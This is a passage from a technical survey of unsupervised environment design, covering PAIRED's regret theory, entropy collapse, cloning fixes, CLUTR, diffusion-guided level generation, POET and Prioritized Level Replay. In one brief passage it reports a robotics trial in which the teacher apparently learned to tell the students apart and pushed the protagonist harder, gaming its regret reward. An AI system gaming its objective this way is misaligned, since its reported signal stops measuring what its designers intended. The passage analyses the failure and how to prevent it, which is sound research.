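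In the five-level table, a designer who maximises the average score will always choose a policy that fails some level, however accurately they estimate the levels' frequencies. At least one of the five levels must come up no more than 20% of the time, and the policy that fails only that level averages at least 80, which beats A's 75.

The maze reward, however, does not meet the theorem's conditions. A success at the last possible step earns a reward of 0.1 and a very quick one earns nearly 1, so rewards for success vary by about 0.9, while the gap between the slowest success and failure is only 0.1. The guarantee can therefore fail. For example, a student might have only two policies available. The first solves every maze but takes 240 steps on one that needs only 10, for a regret of 0.83. The second is optimal on that maze but never solves a long one whose shortest route takes 200 steps.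 The best possible return on the long maze is 0.28, so the second policy's largest regret is 0.28. Minimax regret selects the second policy even though it fails a solvable maze.

A smaller bonus for speed would fix this. If we ignore discounting, a reward of 1 − c(M/T) meets the condition on successes whenever c is below 0.5. But a smaller bonus also weakens the teacher's incentive to start with easy mazes. At c = 0.4, the rewards for the 50-step and 150-step mazes in the table above would be 0.92 and 0.76, much closer together than the original 0.82 and 0.46.

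### What an equilibrium would guarantee

The theorem about success says nothing about whether training finds a minimax regret policy. Dennis and colleagues' second theorem connects the two. It makes two assumptions:

- The teacher, antagonist and protagonist are at a Nash equilibrium, so none of them can gain by changing its own strategy alone.
- The teacher and antagonist are jointly making their best response to the protagonist, so they could not gain by changing both their strategies at once either.

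The argument treats the teacher and the antagonist as one player, who picks a level and a way of playing it. This player tries to maximize regret and the protagonist tries to minimize it, so the game is zero-sum. By the minimax theorem, a player's equilibrium strategy in such a game also minimizes its worst-case loss. The protagonist's loss is its regret, so at equilibrium it plays a minimax regret policy.

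The assumption about joint responses is needed because three players can get stuck where two would not. Suppose the teacher always sets an empty room, which both students cross perfectly, and neither student can solve a maze. If only the teacher changes and sets the maze, both students fail and the teacher still earns nothing. If only the antagonist changes and learns the maze, the rewards stay the same because the teacher never sets it. No player gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the protagonist cannot solve the maze. The teacher would have to set the maze and the antagonist solve it at the same time to reveal the protagonist's failure.

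Dennis and colleagues could prove only that, without coordination between the teacher and the antagonist, the protagonist at equilibrium does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist, so regret at equilibrium cannot be above zero, and if some other level gave positive regret, the teacher would switch to it. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) write in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* that the protagonist then only has to become as good as the antagonist, and it stops improving if the antagonist gets stuck.

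Together, the two results show how strong the assumption of joint responses is. If the teacher and antagonist choose independently, the regret at equilibrium is at most zero, because the protagonist can copy the antagonist. If they also cannot raise the regret by changing their strategies together, then no policy beats the protagonist on any level. Both assumptions can therefore hold only where a single policy is optimal on every level. No such policy exists at the fork. The proof's merged player could toss one coin, hide the goal accordingly and send the antagonist straight to it. PAIRED's antagonist is a separate network without access to the goal's location, so it has to guess, as the protagonist does.

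More recent papers state some of these conditions explicitly. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) guarantees that the student can solve every solvable level, provided that the environment meets the reward conditions and training reaches an equilibrium. *SPADE* (2026), which rewards an environment designer for the regret of a reasoning agent, proves that regret is zero at any equilibrium in which neither side randomises, but its assumptions guarantee that a policy that is optimal everywhere exists.

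### The maze experiments of 2020

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random levels and with the minimax adversary, using five training runs per method. They also tested a minimax method with small populations of teachers and students. It was their nearest equivalent to POET, a 2019 method that evolves obstacle courses for a walking robot.

One measure of progress was the shortest-path length of the mazes that students solved. The PAIRED teacher gradually increased the number of walls and the length of the routes, and its students came to solve longer mazes than those of any other method. Students of both minimax methods did about as well as students trained on random mazes. The researchers chose each method's settings to maximise this same measure, which probably inflates all the results, though they put equal effort into tuning every method.

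They chose the settings for the zero-shot transfer test on separate validation mazes. Each method had five students, and each student made ten attempts at each test level. All the methods did well on levels that differed from training only in the number of walls, except that the minimax students did noticeably worse with 50 walls. The differences were larger on the harder, human-designed levels, where PAIRED's success rates of 40% on Labyrinth and 18% on Maze were well ahead of the other methods'. The 18% is 9 successes in 50 attempts, and Jaques and Dennis wrote that PAIRED could "occasionally" solve the two hardest levels.

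The 2020 comparison with random levels was unequal. The random mazes had at most 25 walls, while PAIRED's teacher could place 50, according to *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), whose joint first authors include PAIRED's first author, Michael Dennis. When the 2021 team gave both methods 50 walls, random levels beat PAIRED. Students trained on the random levels could solve almost all the test mazes after about 500 million steps, a sixth of the training PAIRED received in 2020. Long corridors are rare in random mazes, as calculated earlier, but random mazes with 50 walls evidently contain enough structure to learn from.

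The team therefore made its main comparison with 25 walls for every method, ten runs each and 250 million steps. Across eight test mazes, the average return was 0.4 for random levels, 0.2 for PAIRED and 0.0 for the minimax adversary. On Labyrinth, PAIRED scored 0.3 and random levels 0.2, a difference within the margin of error, and both scored 0.0 on Maze. The students trained for a much shorter time than in the original experiment and saw a 7 by 7 patch instead of a 5 by 5 one. PAIRED kept its advantage over the minimax adversary but not over random levels. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* traces PAIRED's weak results partly to entropy collapse in the teacher and, in car racing, to a protagonist that falls behind the antagonist and never recovers.

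### Levels that change during an episode

The maze teacher finishes the maze before the students start, but with the simulated hopping robot, the teacher chose extra torques for the joints at every time step. The minimax adversary made hopping impossible once it reached full strength. PAIRED's teacher, given the same strength, also lowered the robot's reward but kept the task feasible, because torques that defeated both students would have earned it nothing. PAIRED's students also did better when the researchers later varied the robot's physical properties.

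In this experiment both students received the same torques, and the teacher could see only the time step. These restrictions may have mattered. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes from AI researchers, describes another robotics trial of PAIRED, in which the teacher altered the resistance of a joint during the episode. Training failed. The teacher appeared to tell the students apart, pushing the protagonist noticeably harder and making the task easier for the antagonist.

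The researchers never fully established how the teacher could tell which student was playing. The two students may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's current state showed which one was controlling it. The antagonist might also have learned to return to states that the teacher could recognise, since both gained from a larger difference in scores.

Whatever the mechanism, the difference in returns no longer measured regret, because the students faced different levels and the formula compares two policies on the same level θ. Fixing the level before either student plays prevents this, as does hiding the students' behaviour from the teacher and applying the same forces to both.

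### Training the students on reward or on regret

In theory, it makes no difference whether the students maximise regret or their ordinary reward. While the other players stay fixed, the other student's return is a constant, and subtracting a constant does not change which policy is best. In practice the choice matters, because the other student's return varies from episode to episode for reasons the student can neither see nor influence.

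The timing of the antagonist's subtracted return also matters. Suppose the antagonist's best return is 0.82 and the protagonist earns a reward of 0.64 by reaching the goal at step 100. If the whole 0.82 is subtracted at the end, the protagonist gets −0.18 at the moment it reaches the goal, which makes learning difficult. Dennis and colleagues therefore spread the penalty over the 250 possible steps, at about 0.0033 per step. The protagonist then finishes with 0.31 if it reaches the goal at step 100 and −0.82 if it never does. This is no longer strictly the regret, since a shorter episode also incurs fewer penalties.

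Students trained on plain reward learned to solve longer mazes than students trained on regret, which Dennis and colleagues attribute to regret being a very noisy signal. In the transfer test, however, the best settings trained students on regret, so the 40% and 18% come from students trained differently from those in the maze-length results. The researchers suggest that regret may become more reliable as the other student's behavior stabilizes. They also changed other settings between the two experiments, including the size of the teacher's network and its entropy bonus, so the results do not show that regret is better for transfer.

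### Doing without a fixed antagonist

If the protagonist only has to match the antagonist, a stronger antagonist should help. Dennis and colleagues worried that a fixed one could get stuck and hold back the whole curriculum, so they tried choosing the antagonist afresh on each level. With K students, the teacher's reward becomes the best return in the group minus the group's average:

Regret_pop = max_i U(τ^i) − (1/K) Σ_j U(τ^j)

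Here τ^i is the episode that student i plays. One variant used populations of both students and teachers. Another, Flexible PAIRED, needed less compute because it used one teacher and two students, and it treated whichever student did better as the antagonist. For two students, the formula reduces to half the absolute difference between their returns. If the returns are 0.82 and 0, the teacher's reward is 0.41.

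Both variants solved shorter mazes than ordinary PAIRED and transferred less well, although they still did better than the minimax adversary and random levels with 25 walls. Dennis and colleagues attributed this to the loss of coordination, since a teacher cannot keep coordinating with an antagonist whose identity keeps changing. That explanation fits the second theorem, but they did not test coordination separately from the other changes, and they asked for tests in other domains.

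The first such test, by Gur and colleagues in 2021, gave the opposite result. The teacher assembled websites from 40 kinds of component, including menus, text boxes and product displays, and the students had to find and fill in the right fields. Ordinary PAIRED failed to learn, while Flexible PAIRED did considerably better. The researchers' explanation is that two separate students earn very similar rewards early on, which makes the regret too small to guide the teacher, whereas the flexible version gives a consistently positive signal. But the flexible formula doesn't make a small difference larger, so its benefit more likely comes from the sign. It gives the teacher a positive reward for any level that separates the students, whereas fixed roles make the reward negative when the protagonist is ahead.

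Even the flexible version gave the teacher little guidance when a page had many wrong buttons and only one right one, because both students failed in much the same way. Gur and colleagues added a second objective, which encourages the teacher to use fewer components while the better student scores badly and more once it scores well. This objective improved both ordinary and flexible PAIRED, and combining it with the flexible version gave success rates above 80% on the easiest versions of some unseen test sites, which included login, payment and flight-booking forms.

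Gur and colleagues (2022) extended this to a population of students and made the adjustment explicit. If the best student's return is above one threshold, the teacher earns a bonus of N/N_max, where N is the number of components it used and N_max is the maximum allowed. If the best return is below a lower threshold, the teacher loses the same amount. For a site with half the maximum number of components, the teacher therefore gains 0.5 when the best student succeeds and loses 0.5 when every student fails. Students trained this way solved about 90% of the most difficult tasks, four times the rate of the strongest alternative. But the bonus works only where the number of components is a fair measure of difficulty, and the designer has to set the two thresholds by hand.

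## How a trained teacher fails and what repairs it

PAIRED's teacher is a reinforcement learning agent, and its task is harder than the tasks it sets. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues attribute the fact that PAIRED does worse in practice than its theory suggests to three features of the teacher's task.

One reason a trained teacher fails is that the students change while it learns. The teacher's reward for a given maze falls as the protagonist gets better at it, so what the teacher has learned about that maze goes out of date.

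The teacher also gets only one reward for a whole maze. It makes 52 choices to build a maze with 50 walls, and the reward does not show which of them mattered. If a single well-placed wall made the maze worth solving, the update still makes all 52 choices more probable. Some walls may stand in corners that neither student ever saw, and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* notes that these only add noise.

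Finally, the space of designs is very large. Each choice is among 169 squares, and *CLUTR* (Azad, Gur and colleagues, 2022) explains that the problem is worse because the teacher can build the same level in many different orders. A wall four squares long can be built in 24 orders, and a set of 50 wall squares in about 3 × 10^64. The paper puts most weight on a related difficulty, which is that the teacher has to learn both what levels look like and which ones suit the students, at the same time and from the same rewards.

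### Levels that teach nothing from the start

A teacher with random weights builds random levels, and it learns only if the two students perform differently on some of them. This is probably why PAIRED's scanning teacher, which chose one of four actions for each square in turn, did so badly. Dennis and colleagues suspected that impossible mazes were the cause.

Another possible explanation is that many of the scanning teacher's first mazes were trivial rather than impossible. Whenever this teacher chose the start or the goal again, that object moved to the current square, so only the last choice counted. If an untrained teacher picks its four actions about equally often, the start and goal will both end up in the bottom row about 95% of the time, usually a few squares apart. Walls will fill about a quarter of the grid, about as much as when an untrained teacher names 50 squares at random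 and repeats some of them. Dennis and colleagues did not test their explanation, and this one is also untested.

In either case, the teacher's reward stays close to zero from the first update. The share of levels that at least one student solves will be near zero if the levels are impossible and near one if they are trivial. Checking before training starts takes less compute. The builder can draw a few hundred levels from the untrained teacher and measure their shortest paths. If the levels are bad, the builder can change the teacher's set of actions, as Dennis and colleagues did, or first train the generator on sensible examples, as with Goal GAN.

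### Entropy collapse

A teacher that starts well can still stop exploring. Policy gradient makes rewarded choices more probable, and with so many possible mazes, the teacher can settle on a few designs before it has tried most kinds. Mediratta and colleagues trained PAIRED on mazes of up to 25 walls and saw the teacher's entropy fall sharply before training ended. The number of walls also fell sharply, and the teacher often built empty mazes.

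The two signs are probably connected. Repeat placements on a square add no walls, so a teacher that spreads 25 placements evenly over the grid builds about 23 walls, while one that has narrowed to eight squares builds at most eight. (A policy could also have low entropy because it names 25 different squares in a fixed order, so it is worth logging both entropy and wall counts.)

This problem doesn't show in the students' training returns. Both students did about equally well on the sparse mazes because a nearly empty room is easy to cross. Someone who watched only the returns would think both were competent until the students tried mazes with more walls.

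To counter the collapse, Mediratta and colleagues added an entropy bonus c × H to the objective that PPO maximises, where H is the policy's entropy and c is a small coefficient. With c at 0.05, the bonus is 0.26 for a teacher that chooses evenly among all 169 squares and 0.10 for one that chooses evenly among eight. Narrowing down therefore has a cost, which the extra regret has to outweigh. All three players received a bonus, with these coefficients:

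| Training environment | Teacher | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes with up to 25 walls | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Mazes with 0 to 60 walls | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Car racing | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Across 12 unfamiliar mazes, with five training runs per method, the bonus raised the mean solve rate from 0.24 to 0.45 for students trained with 25 walls and from 0.21 to 0.52 for students trained with 0 to 60 walls. The teacher and the students both got the bonus, so the experiment does not show whose exploration had been the problem.

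PAIRED had used this bonus before. In 2020, Dennis and colleagues set the teacher's coefficient to 0.1 in their transfer experiments, where PAIRED did well, and to 0 in their experiments on maze length. Mediratta and colleagues started from a plain PAIRED with a coefficient of 0 for every player. They took that setting from the 2021 comparison in which PAIRED did worse than random levels, so the missing bonus may partly explain that result.

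### A protagonist that falls behind

Car racing produced a different failure. The teacher draws a closed track by choosing 12 control points, and the students drive it from an overhead picture, with a reward for each new piece of track and a small penalty for time. In Mediratta and colleagues' runs of plain PAIRED, both students used the same algorithm on the same tracks, but the protagonist did worse from early on, and its return levelled off while the antagonist's stayed high. After about 2 million steps the tracks became much simpler, and at 5 million the protagonist still could not drive the plain round tracks that the antagonist found easy.

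PAIRED's teacher earns the highest reward for the easiest level that the protagonist fails. This produces a good curriculum only if the protagonist can still learn. If early training on a driving task has left the protagonist with bad habits and too little exploration to unlearn them, the teacher will keep setting the same easy track indefinitely.

High regret in the logs can therefore mean that training has stalled. Azad and colleagues found that their own method settled at a lower regret than PAIRED did, and its students performed better on unfamiliar levels. A lasting gap between the students, together with levels that are getting simpler, indicates this failure. A teacher that treats the students unequally, as in the robotics trial that Dharna and colleagues describe, would also produce a lasting gap. Running both students on a fixed set of random levels would help distinguish the two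 cases, because a protagonist that has fallen behind should do worse there too.

The entropy bonus also raised the protagonist's mean return from 26 to 498 on 20 test tracks modelled on Formula One circuits. Another option is Flexible PAIRED, which has no fixed antagonist. Azad and colleagues found that this change alone improved PAIRED considerably in car racing.

### Letting the students copy each other

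A protagonist that has fallen behind has an expert at hand, because the antagonist is already solving the levels. Mediratta and colleagues borrowed behavioural cloning from the robot-arm version of asymmetric self-play and added it to the protagonist's training loss:

L(φ) = L_PPO(φ) + β E[D_KL(π′(a|s) ‖ π_φ(a|s))]

Here π_φ is the protagonist's policy, with weights φ, π′ is the antagonist's policy, and β sets the strength of the copying. The average is over situations s that the protagonist reaches, so the antagonist's network has to supply its action probabilities for those situations. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies agree and large when the protagonist rarely takes an action that the antagonist favours. Suppose the antagonist steps forward with probability 0.9 and turns left or right with probability 0.05 each. The divergence is 0.70 for a protagonist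 that chooses evenly among the three actions, and 3.82 for one that steps forward only 1% of the time and otherwise turns left or right equally often.

In the two-way version, the antagonist also copies the protagonist. The researchers applied the cloning term every 10 updates with β = 0.5 for car racing, and every 25 updates with β = 0.1 for the mazes with 25 walls.

The table below gives mean solve rates over five runs for the mazes and mean returns over ten runs for car racing. The last row shows the best result from a method that stores and replays levels without training a teacher. That method was Robust PLR in the first and third columns and ACCEL, which also makes small edits to the stored levels, in the second.

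| Method | Mazes, 25 walls | Mazes, 0 to 60 walls | Car racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.24 | 0.21 | 26 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.45 | 0.52 | 498 |
| One-way cloning | 0.18 | 0.49 | 129 |
| Two-way cloning | 0.18 | 0.11 | 220 |
| One-way cloning and bonus | 0.59 | 0.47 | 386 |
| Two-way cloning and bonus | 0.39 | 0.45 | 641 |
| Best replay method | 0.64 | 0.61 | 531 |

The entropy bonus helped everywhere, but cloning was much less reliable. In the mazes with 25 walls, students trained with one-way cloning alone never solved five of the 12 test mazes. Adding one-way cloning to the bonus produced the best of the trained teachers in that setting, but in car racing it cut the return from 498 to 386. Two-way cloning with the bonus was the best method of all in car racing, but did no better than the bonus alone in the mazes with 25 walls.

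Mediratta and colleagues conclude that cloning can make students worse on unfamiliar levels when they are not falling behind. That fits the maze results, where the antagonist had mostly practised in sparse rooms and had little worth copying. Cloning also makes the students more alike, and the teacher is rewarded only for the difference between them. This might explain why cloning without the bonus helped so little in the mazes with 25 walls, although nobody isolated the effect.

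The comparison is flawed because the researchers tuned their settings on three of the 12 test mazes and three of the 20 test tracks, but excluding these makes little difference. On the other nine mazes, the averages in the first column are 0.23 for PAIRED, 0.48 for the bonus, 0.58 for the bonus with one-way cloning and 0.63 for Robust PLR. On the other 17 tracks, two-way cloning with the bonus still beats Robust PLR by more than 100 points.

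### Replacing the trained teacher with random edits

One repair is to stop training the teacher. Mediratta and colleagues replaced the teacher network with a form of evolutionary search taken from ACCEL, which leaves no teacher network whose entropy could collapse. The system generates random levels and stores those with the largest difference between the two students' returns. It then trains the students on stored levels, makes random edits to those levels and stores the edited versions where that difference is also large.

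After training on mazes of 0 to 60 walls, the protagonist solved 50% of the test mazes, about the same as the 52% it solved with a trained teacher and an entropy bonus. With flexible roles, it solved only 36%. On the two-dimensional walking robot, evolutionary search beat ordinary PAIRED but not ACCEL.

In a smaller follow-up with ten runs per method, evolutionary search with one-way cloning reached 0.79, slightly ahead of ACCEL's 0.75. Adding the entropy bonus lowered this to 0.61. The bonus may have helped earlier mainly by keeping the trained teacher's choices broad. Without a trained teacher, it only makes the students act more randomly.

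ACCEL scored 0.61 in the earlier experiment, on the same 12 test mazes with five runs. A method's average can evidently change by more than 0.1 between experiments, so the smaller differences in the table's maze columns mean little. The rise from 0.21 to 0.52 with the entropy bonus is probably real, but the methods between 0.45 and 0.52 could easily change order if the experiment were repeated.

### Learning what levels look like first

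Azad and colleagues kept a trained teacher but gave it an easier task. Their method, CLUTR, first trains a variational autoencoder on random levels. Its encoder compresses each level into a short list of numbers, and its decoder turns the list back into a level. No student has to play these levels, so generating a million or more of them takes little compute. When the teacher starts training, it chooses one list of numbers, the frozen decoder builds the level, and the teacher gets the same regret reward as in PAIRED.

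The teacher now makes one choice per level instead of 52, so it is clear which choice earned the reward. Azad and colleagues also sorted each training level's list of wall positions, so that the autoencoder receives each maze's walls in only one order.

CLUTR's return on the Formula One tracks was 10.6 times PAIRED's, partly because PAIRED had learned very little. When both methods used flexible regret, CLUTR was 82% better. Its solve rate across 16 test mazes was 45% higher than PAIRED's with standard regret and 35% higher with flexible regret.

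Two further experiments in car racing, both with standard regret, tested the explanation. Performance fell by 29% when the decoder kept learning from regret during the curriculum. It fell by 31% when Azad and colleagues left the training levels unsorted, even though the autoencoder in that experiment had ten times as much data and trained for five times as long. So freezing the decoder and sorting the levels both help. But both weakened versions still scored more than seven times as much as PAIRED, so most of the gain probably came from the features they shared, a pretrained decoder and a single choice per level.

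In car racing, CLUTR with flexible regret did 38% better than training on random levels and 14% worse than Robust PLR. CLUTR also depends on the data used to train its autoencoder. Long corridors are rare in random mazes, so an autoencoder trained on such mazes may not be good at building them.

### Steering a diffusion model with regret

*Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) does not use reinforcement learning for the teacher. It uses a diffusion model, which makes an example by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. The model is trained on 10 million random mazes before the student begins to learn. Without guidance, it generates new random mazes. The paper's method, ADD, guides each step towards mazes with higher regret.

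They began by changing the game so that variety counts directly:

min over π, max over Λ of E[Regret(π, θ)] + (1/ω) H(Λ)

Λ is the teacher's distribution over levels, H(Λ) is its entropy, and ω sets how much regret matters relative to variety. For a fixed student, the best distribution has a simple form:

Λ(θ) ∝ exp(ω Regret(π, θ))

When ω is 5, a level with a regret of 0.8 is about 20 times (e³) as likely as one with a regret of 0.2. Levels with low regret become rare, but none disappears. This approach encourages variety in the finished levels, whereas PAIRED's entropy bonus encourages it in each of the teacher's choices.

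To push the noise in the right direction, ADD must estimate how regret would change if the level changed slightly. It trains an "environment critic" network to predict the distribution of returns that the student might get on a level. The estimated regret is the average of the best few predicted returns minus the average of all of them, so ADD needs no antagonist. If the critic predicts that the student is equally likely to get 0.82 or 0, the best few returns average 0.82, all of them average 0.41, and the estimated regret is 0.41. A level that the student is certain to fail gets an estimate of zero, which excludes impossible mazes but also solvable ones that are far beyond the student. ADD can calculate how each part of the level affects the estimate, so it does not have to infer from a single reward which wall mattered.

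After 250 million steps, ADD's students solved 85% of attempts on 12 test mazes, compared with 72% for ACCEL's. Students trained with the same diffusion model but without regret guidance solved 63%, about the same as those trained on random levels, so the improvement came from the guidance. ACCEL uses some of its steps to evaluate levels without training on them. ADD's students also solved 72% when trained for half as many steps, which gave them about as many policy updates as ACCEL's.

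Agents trained with PAIRED had a solve rate 8% lower than agents trained on random levels. PAIRED's mazes gained more walls and longer routes in these runs, but when Chung and colleagues plotted the mazes by similarity, PAIRED's ended up in one small region, while ADD's covered far more. A teacher's levels can therefore become complex and still be nearly all alike, which wall counts alone would not show.

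The problem was different in the walking robot task, where random terrain was far too hard for a beginner. The other methods' students averaged returns of zero or below throughout training. ADD made its terrain easier as training went on, and its students earned positive returns and did best on all six test terrains.

ADD's critic learns from episodes played before the student's latest update, so its estimates are always slightly out of date. Chung and colleagues also don't prove that training converges or give a tight bound on the error in estimated regret.

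### What has recurred since

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still report these difficulties. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (January 2026) found that teachers trained by reinforcement learning produced less varied levels even with a high entropy coefficient. The 2023 repair therefore reduces the collapse but does not end it. The paper proposes a teacher that builds each part of a level only when the student first sees it, so the teacher earns rewards throughout the episode.

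*Scaling Multi-Agent Environment Co-Design with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes similar problems in co-design, which involves no curriculum. A co-design algorithm improves an environment, such as a warehouse layout, together with the agents that will work in it. Existing methods collapsed when the layout had many parameters, and they needed too much data because the agents kept changing. The proposed solution is also a guided diffusion model.

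Other researchers have focused on the fact that the student changes as it learns. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) gives the teacher a description of the student's current policy, based on a set of evaluation levels, so that the student's progress does not have to be inferred from the teacher's own rewards. It also trains the teacher partly on synthetic data, and the method beat its baselines with fewer interactions between teacher and student. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) changes the objective so that training can be proved to converge, and its method outperformed earlier ones in two of three environments.

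Replay methods avoid most of these problems and have usually scored higher than trained generators. The reason to keep trained generators is that replay can fail in large environments. Replay depends on random generation to occasionally produce a useful level, and in the larger environments tested in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, that happened too rarely for replay to work.

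## Selecting and mutating levels instead of training a generator

A curriculum does not need a trained teacher. If a fixed list, a random generator or small random edits to existing tasks can supply new tasks with little compute, the teacher only has to choose which ones the student practises. Such a teacher has no network whose exploration could collapse, and it can change its choices as soon as the student's results change.

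### Picking tasks by learning progress

Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, gave the teacher a short list of tasks without saying which were easy. The teacher's reward r for choosing a task is the change in the student's score since it last trained on that task. In the simplest version, the teacher keeps a running average Q(a) of these rewards for each task a:

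Q(a) ← α r + (1 − α) Q(a)

The constant α sets how quickly old results lose weight. Most of the time, the teacher picks the task with the largest absolute value of Q. A large positive value means the student is improving quickly, and a large negative value means it is forgetting the task, so both are reasons to practise. Once the student has mastered a task, its score on that task stops changing and the teacher moves on to others. Because single scores are noisy, other versions fit a line through several recent scores and use its slope.

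With this method, a network learned to add nine-digit numbers faster than with the best hand-designed curriculum. But when the two numbers could differ in length, the hand-designed curriculum was hard to beat, and even choosing lengths at random was competitive. In the video game Minecraft, the tasks ranged from a single room to four rooms separated by walls and lava. Students that trained only on the hardest task made no progress, while the automatic curriculum did about as well as a carefully tuned manual one. Each result is an average of three runs, and Matiisen and colleagues discarded some unsuccessful Minecraft runs, so the results are weak evidence of how reliable the method is.

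The method has trouble distinguishing tasks that are too hard from tasks the student has mastered, because the score is equally flat on both. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) gives an example with three tasks of rising difficulty. Before the student had learned the easiest task, it spent 66% of its training on the two harder ones. Later, it spent 90% on the two tasks it had already learned. The teacher also has to return to each task repeatedly to measure progress, which is practical for five tasks but not for 10^47 mazes.

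### Mutating environments and pairing them with agents

POET creates new environments by mutation, so nobody has to list them in advance. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tested it on a two-legged robot in a two-dimensional obstacle course with gaps, stumps and rough ground. POET keeps a population of courses, each with its own agent, and repeats three operations:

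- It makes new courses by changing existing ones.
- It trains each agent on its own course.
- It tries agents on one another's courses, and an agent that does better than the current one takes over.

An earlier method kept a new environment only if some agent could already solve it. POET also keeps courses that look solvable after some practice, which lets difficulty rise faster. For the walking robot, it keeps courses on which an agent's return is between 50 and 300. Goal GAN uses a range of success rates in the same way, but POET's limits here are specific to this robot's reward.

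POET solved courses that agents could not learn from scratch or through a curriculum that moved gradually towards them. Transfers between courses were essential, so the best preparation for a hard course was sometimes practice on a course that did not resemble an easier version of it. But POET needs a lot of computation and produces a separate specialist for each course, whereas most work on environment design aims for a single agent that can handle any level.

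### Prioritized Level Replay, step by step

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, trained a single agent and took the level generator as given. Their method, PLR, only requires that the generator rebuild the same level whenever it gets the same identifying number. Each episode goes as follows:

1. PLR decides at random whether to use a new level or replay an old one. If the set of training levels is finite, the probability of a replay is the share of the set that the student has already seen. If the supply is unlimited, the designer fixes the probability.
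2. PLR gets the level, either from the generator or from a buffer of stored levels.
3. The student plays the level and trains on the result.
4. PLR gives the level a score based on that episode and records when the student played it. If the buffer is full, a new level replaces the stored level with the lowest replay probability, but only if the new level's score is higher.

The original score is the average size of the critic's errors in predicting the return. These errors should be largest on levels that the student is just beginning to solve, because the critic correctly predicts success on levels the student has mastered and failure on levels it has no chance of solving.

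A score describes the student as it was when it last played the level, so old scores become unreliable. PLR therefore mixes two probabilities, one based on the score and one based on staleness, which is the number of episodes since the level's last use:

P(i) = (1 − ρ) P_S(i) + ρ P_C(i)

P_S(i) = rank(i)^(−1/β) / Σ_j rank(j)^(−1/β)

P_C(i) = (c − C_i) / Σ_j (c − C_j)

Here rank(i) is 1 for the level with the highest score, c is the current episode number, and C_i is the episode in which the student last played level i. A smaller β concentrates practice on the top-ranked levels, and ρ sets the weight of staleness. The table shows a buffer of three levels with β and ρ both at 0.3, as in the 2021 maze experiments.

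| Rank by score | Episodes since last played | P_S | P_C | Replay probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The lowest-ranked level is more likely to be replayed than the middle one because its score is older. Replaying it updates its score, which might move it to the top.

Jiang and colleagues tested PLR on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with generated levels, training on 200 levels per game with ten runs each. On unseen levels, PLR's average return was 28% higher than with uniform sampling, with a significant gain in 10 of the 16 games. A version of Matiisen and colleagues' method gained only 3% and did clearly worse than uniform sampling in one game. Combining PLR with an existing image-augmentation method brought the total gain to 76%.

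PLR helped only when it used both scores and staleness, probably because nearly all the variety in levels has to come from the staleness term. With the β of 0.1 that Jiang and colleagues chose for Procgen, the formula gives the top-ranked level 99.9% of the score-based probability.

In a difficult set of mazes, students trained with PLR on 6,000 levels did better on unseen levels than students trained on levels drawn uniformly from about 4 billion. That comparison had only three runs per method. In the one run examined in detail, PLR gradually moved towards harder levels, although its only information about difficulty came from the scores.

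### Why training on fewer levels can help

Ordinary PLR trains the student on new random levels as well as on replayed ones. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* analyses this as a game with two teachers. A curator chooses the levels for a share p of the student's training, and a generator chooses the rest. The paper calls any such combination dual curriculum design. PLR combines a curator with a random generator, while PAIRED uses a trained generator and no curator.

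By the main theorem, if the student and both teachers are at a Nash equilibrium of this game, the student's policy and the teachers' combined choice of levels form an approximate equilibrium of the simpler game with the curator alone. In that simpler game, no player could gain more than 2B(1 − p) by changing its strategy, where B is the largest possible difference between the two teachers' payoffs. The student may give up some return on the curator's levels to do better on the generator's, but it gains less by doing so when the generator's levels are rare.

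For PLR, suppose that the curator maximises true regret and the generator is random. If returns always lie between B⁻ and B⁺, the student's worst-case regret at equilibrium exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most

2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

With returns between 0 and 1 and p = 0.9, this bound is 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2. At p = 0.5 it is 1, which adds no constraint because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. The experiments in the same paper used a replay rate of 0.5, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee for ordinary PLR in those experiments.

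An example from the paper's appendix shows that the harm can be real. The version below sets p to 0.5 and has two special levels and a thousand ordinary ones. The student chooses among four policies, or mixes them at random:

| Policy | Special level 1 | Special level 2 | Each ordinary level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.52 | 0 | 0.26 |
| D | 0 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Mixing A and B evenly gives a worst-case regret of 0.5, the lowest possible. But half of the student's training levels are random, and A and B get almost no return on those. If the curator alternates between the two special levels, A and B each average about 0.25 over all training levels, while C and D each average 0.26. The student therefore settles on an even mix of C and D, which gets 0.26 on each special level, a regret of 0.74. Compared with the even mix of A and B, this raises average return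 by about 0.01 but worst-case regret by 0.24.

If the student trains only on the curator's levels, p is 1 and the bound falls to zero. Robust PLR does this by not updating the policy on new random levels, which the student still plays so that they can be scored. With a replay rate of 0.5, half of the episodes therefore produce no training. The theorem predicts that skipping these updates is worthwhile, but only at equilibrium, and it doesn't show that training reaches one. Robust PLR also uses scores that estimate regret more directly than the original PLR score did.

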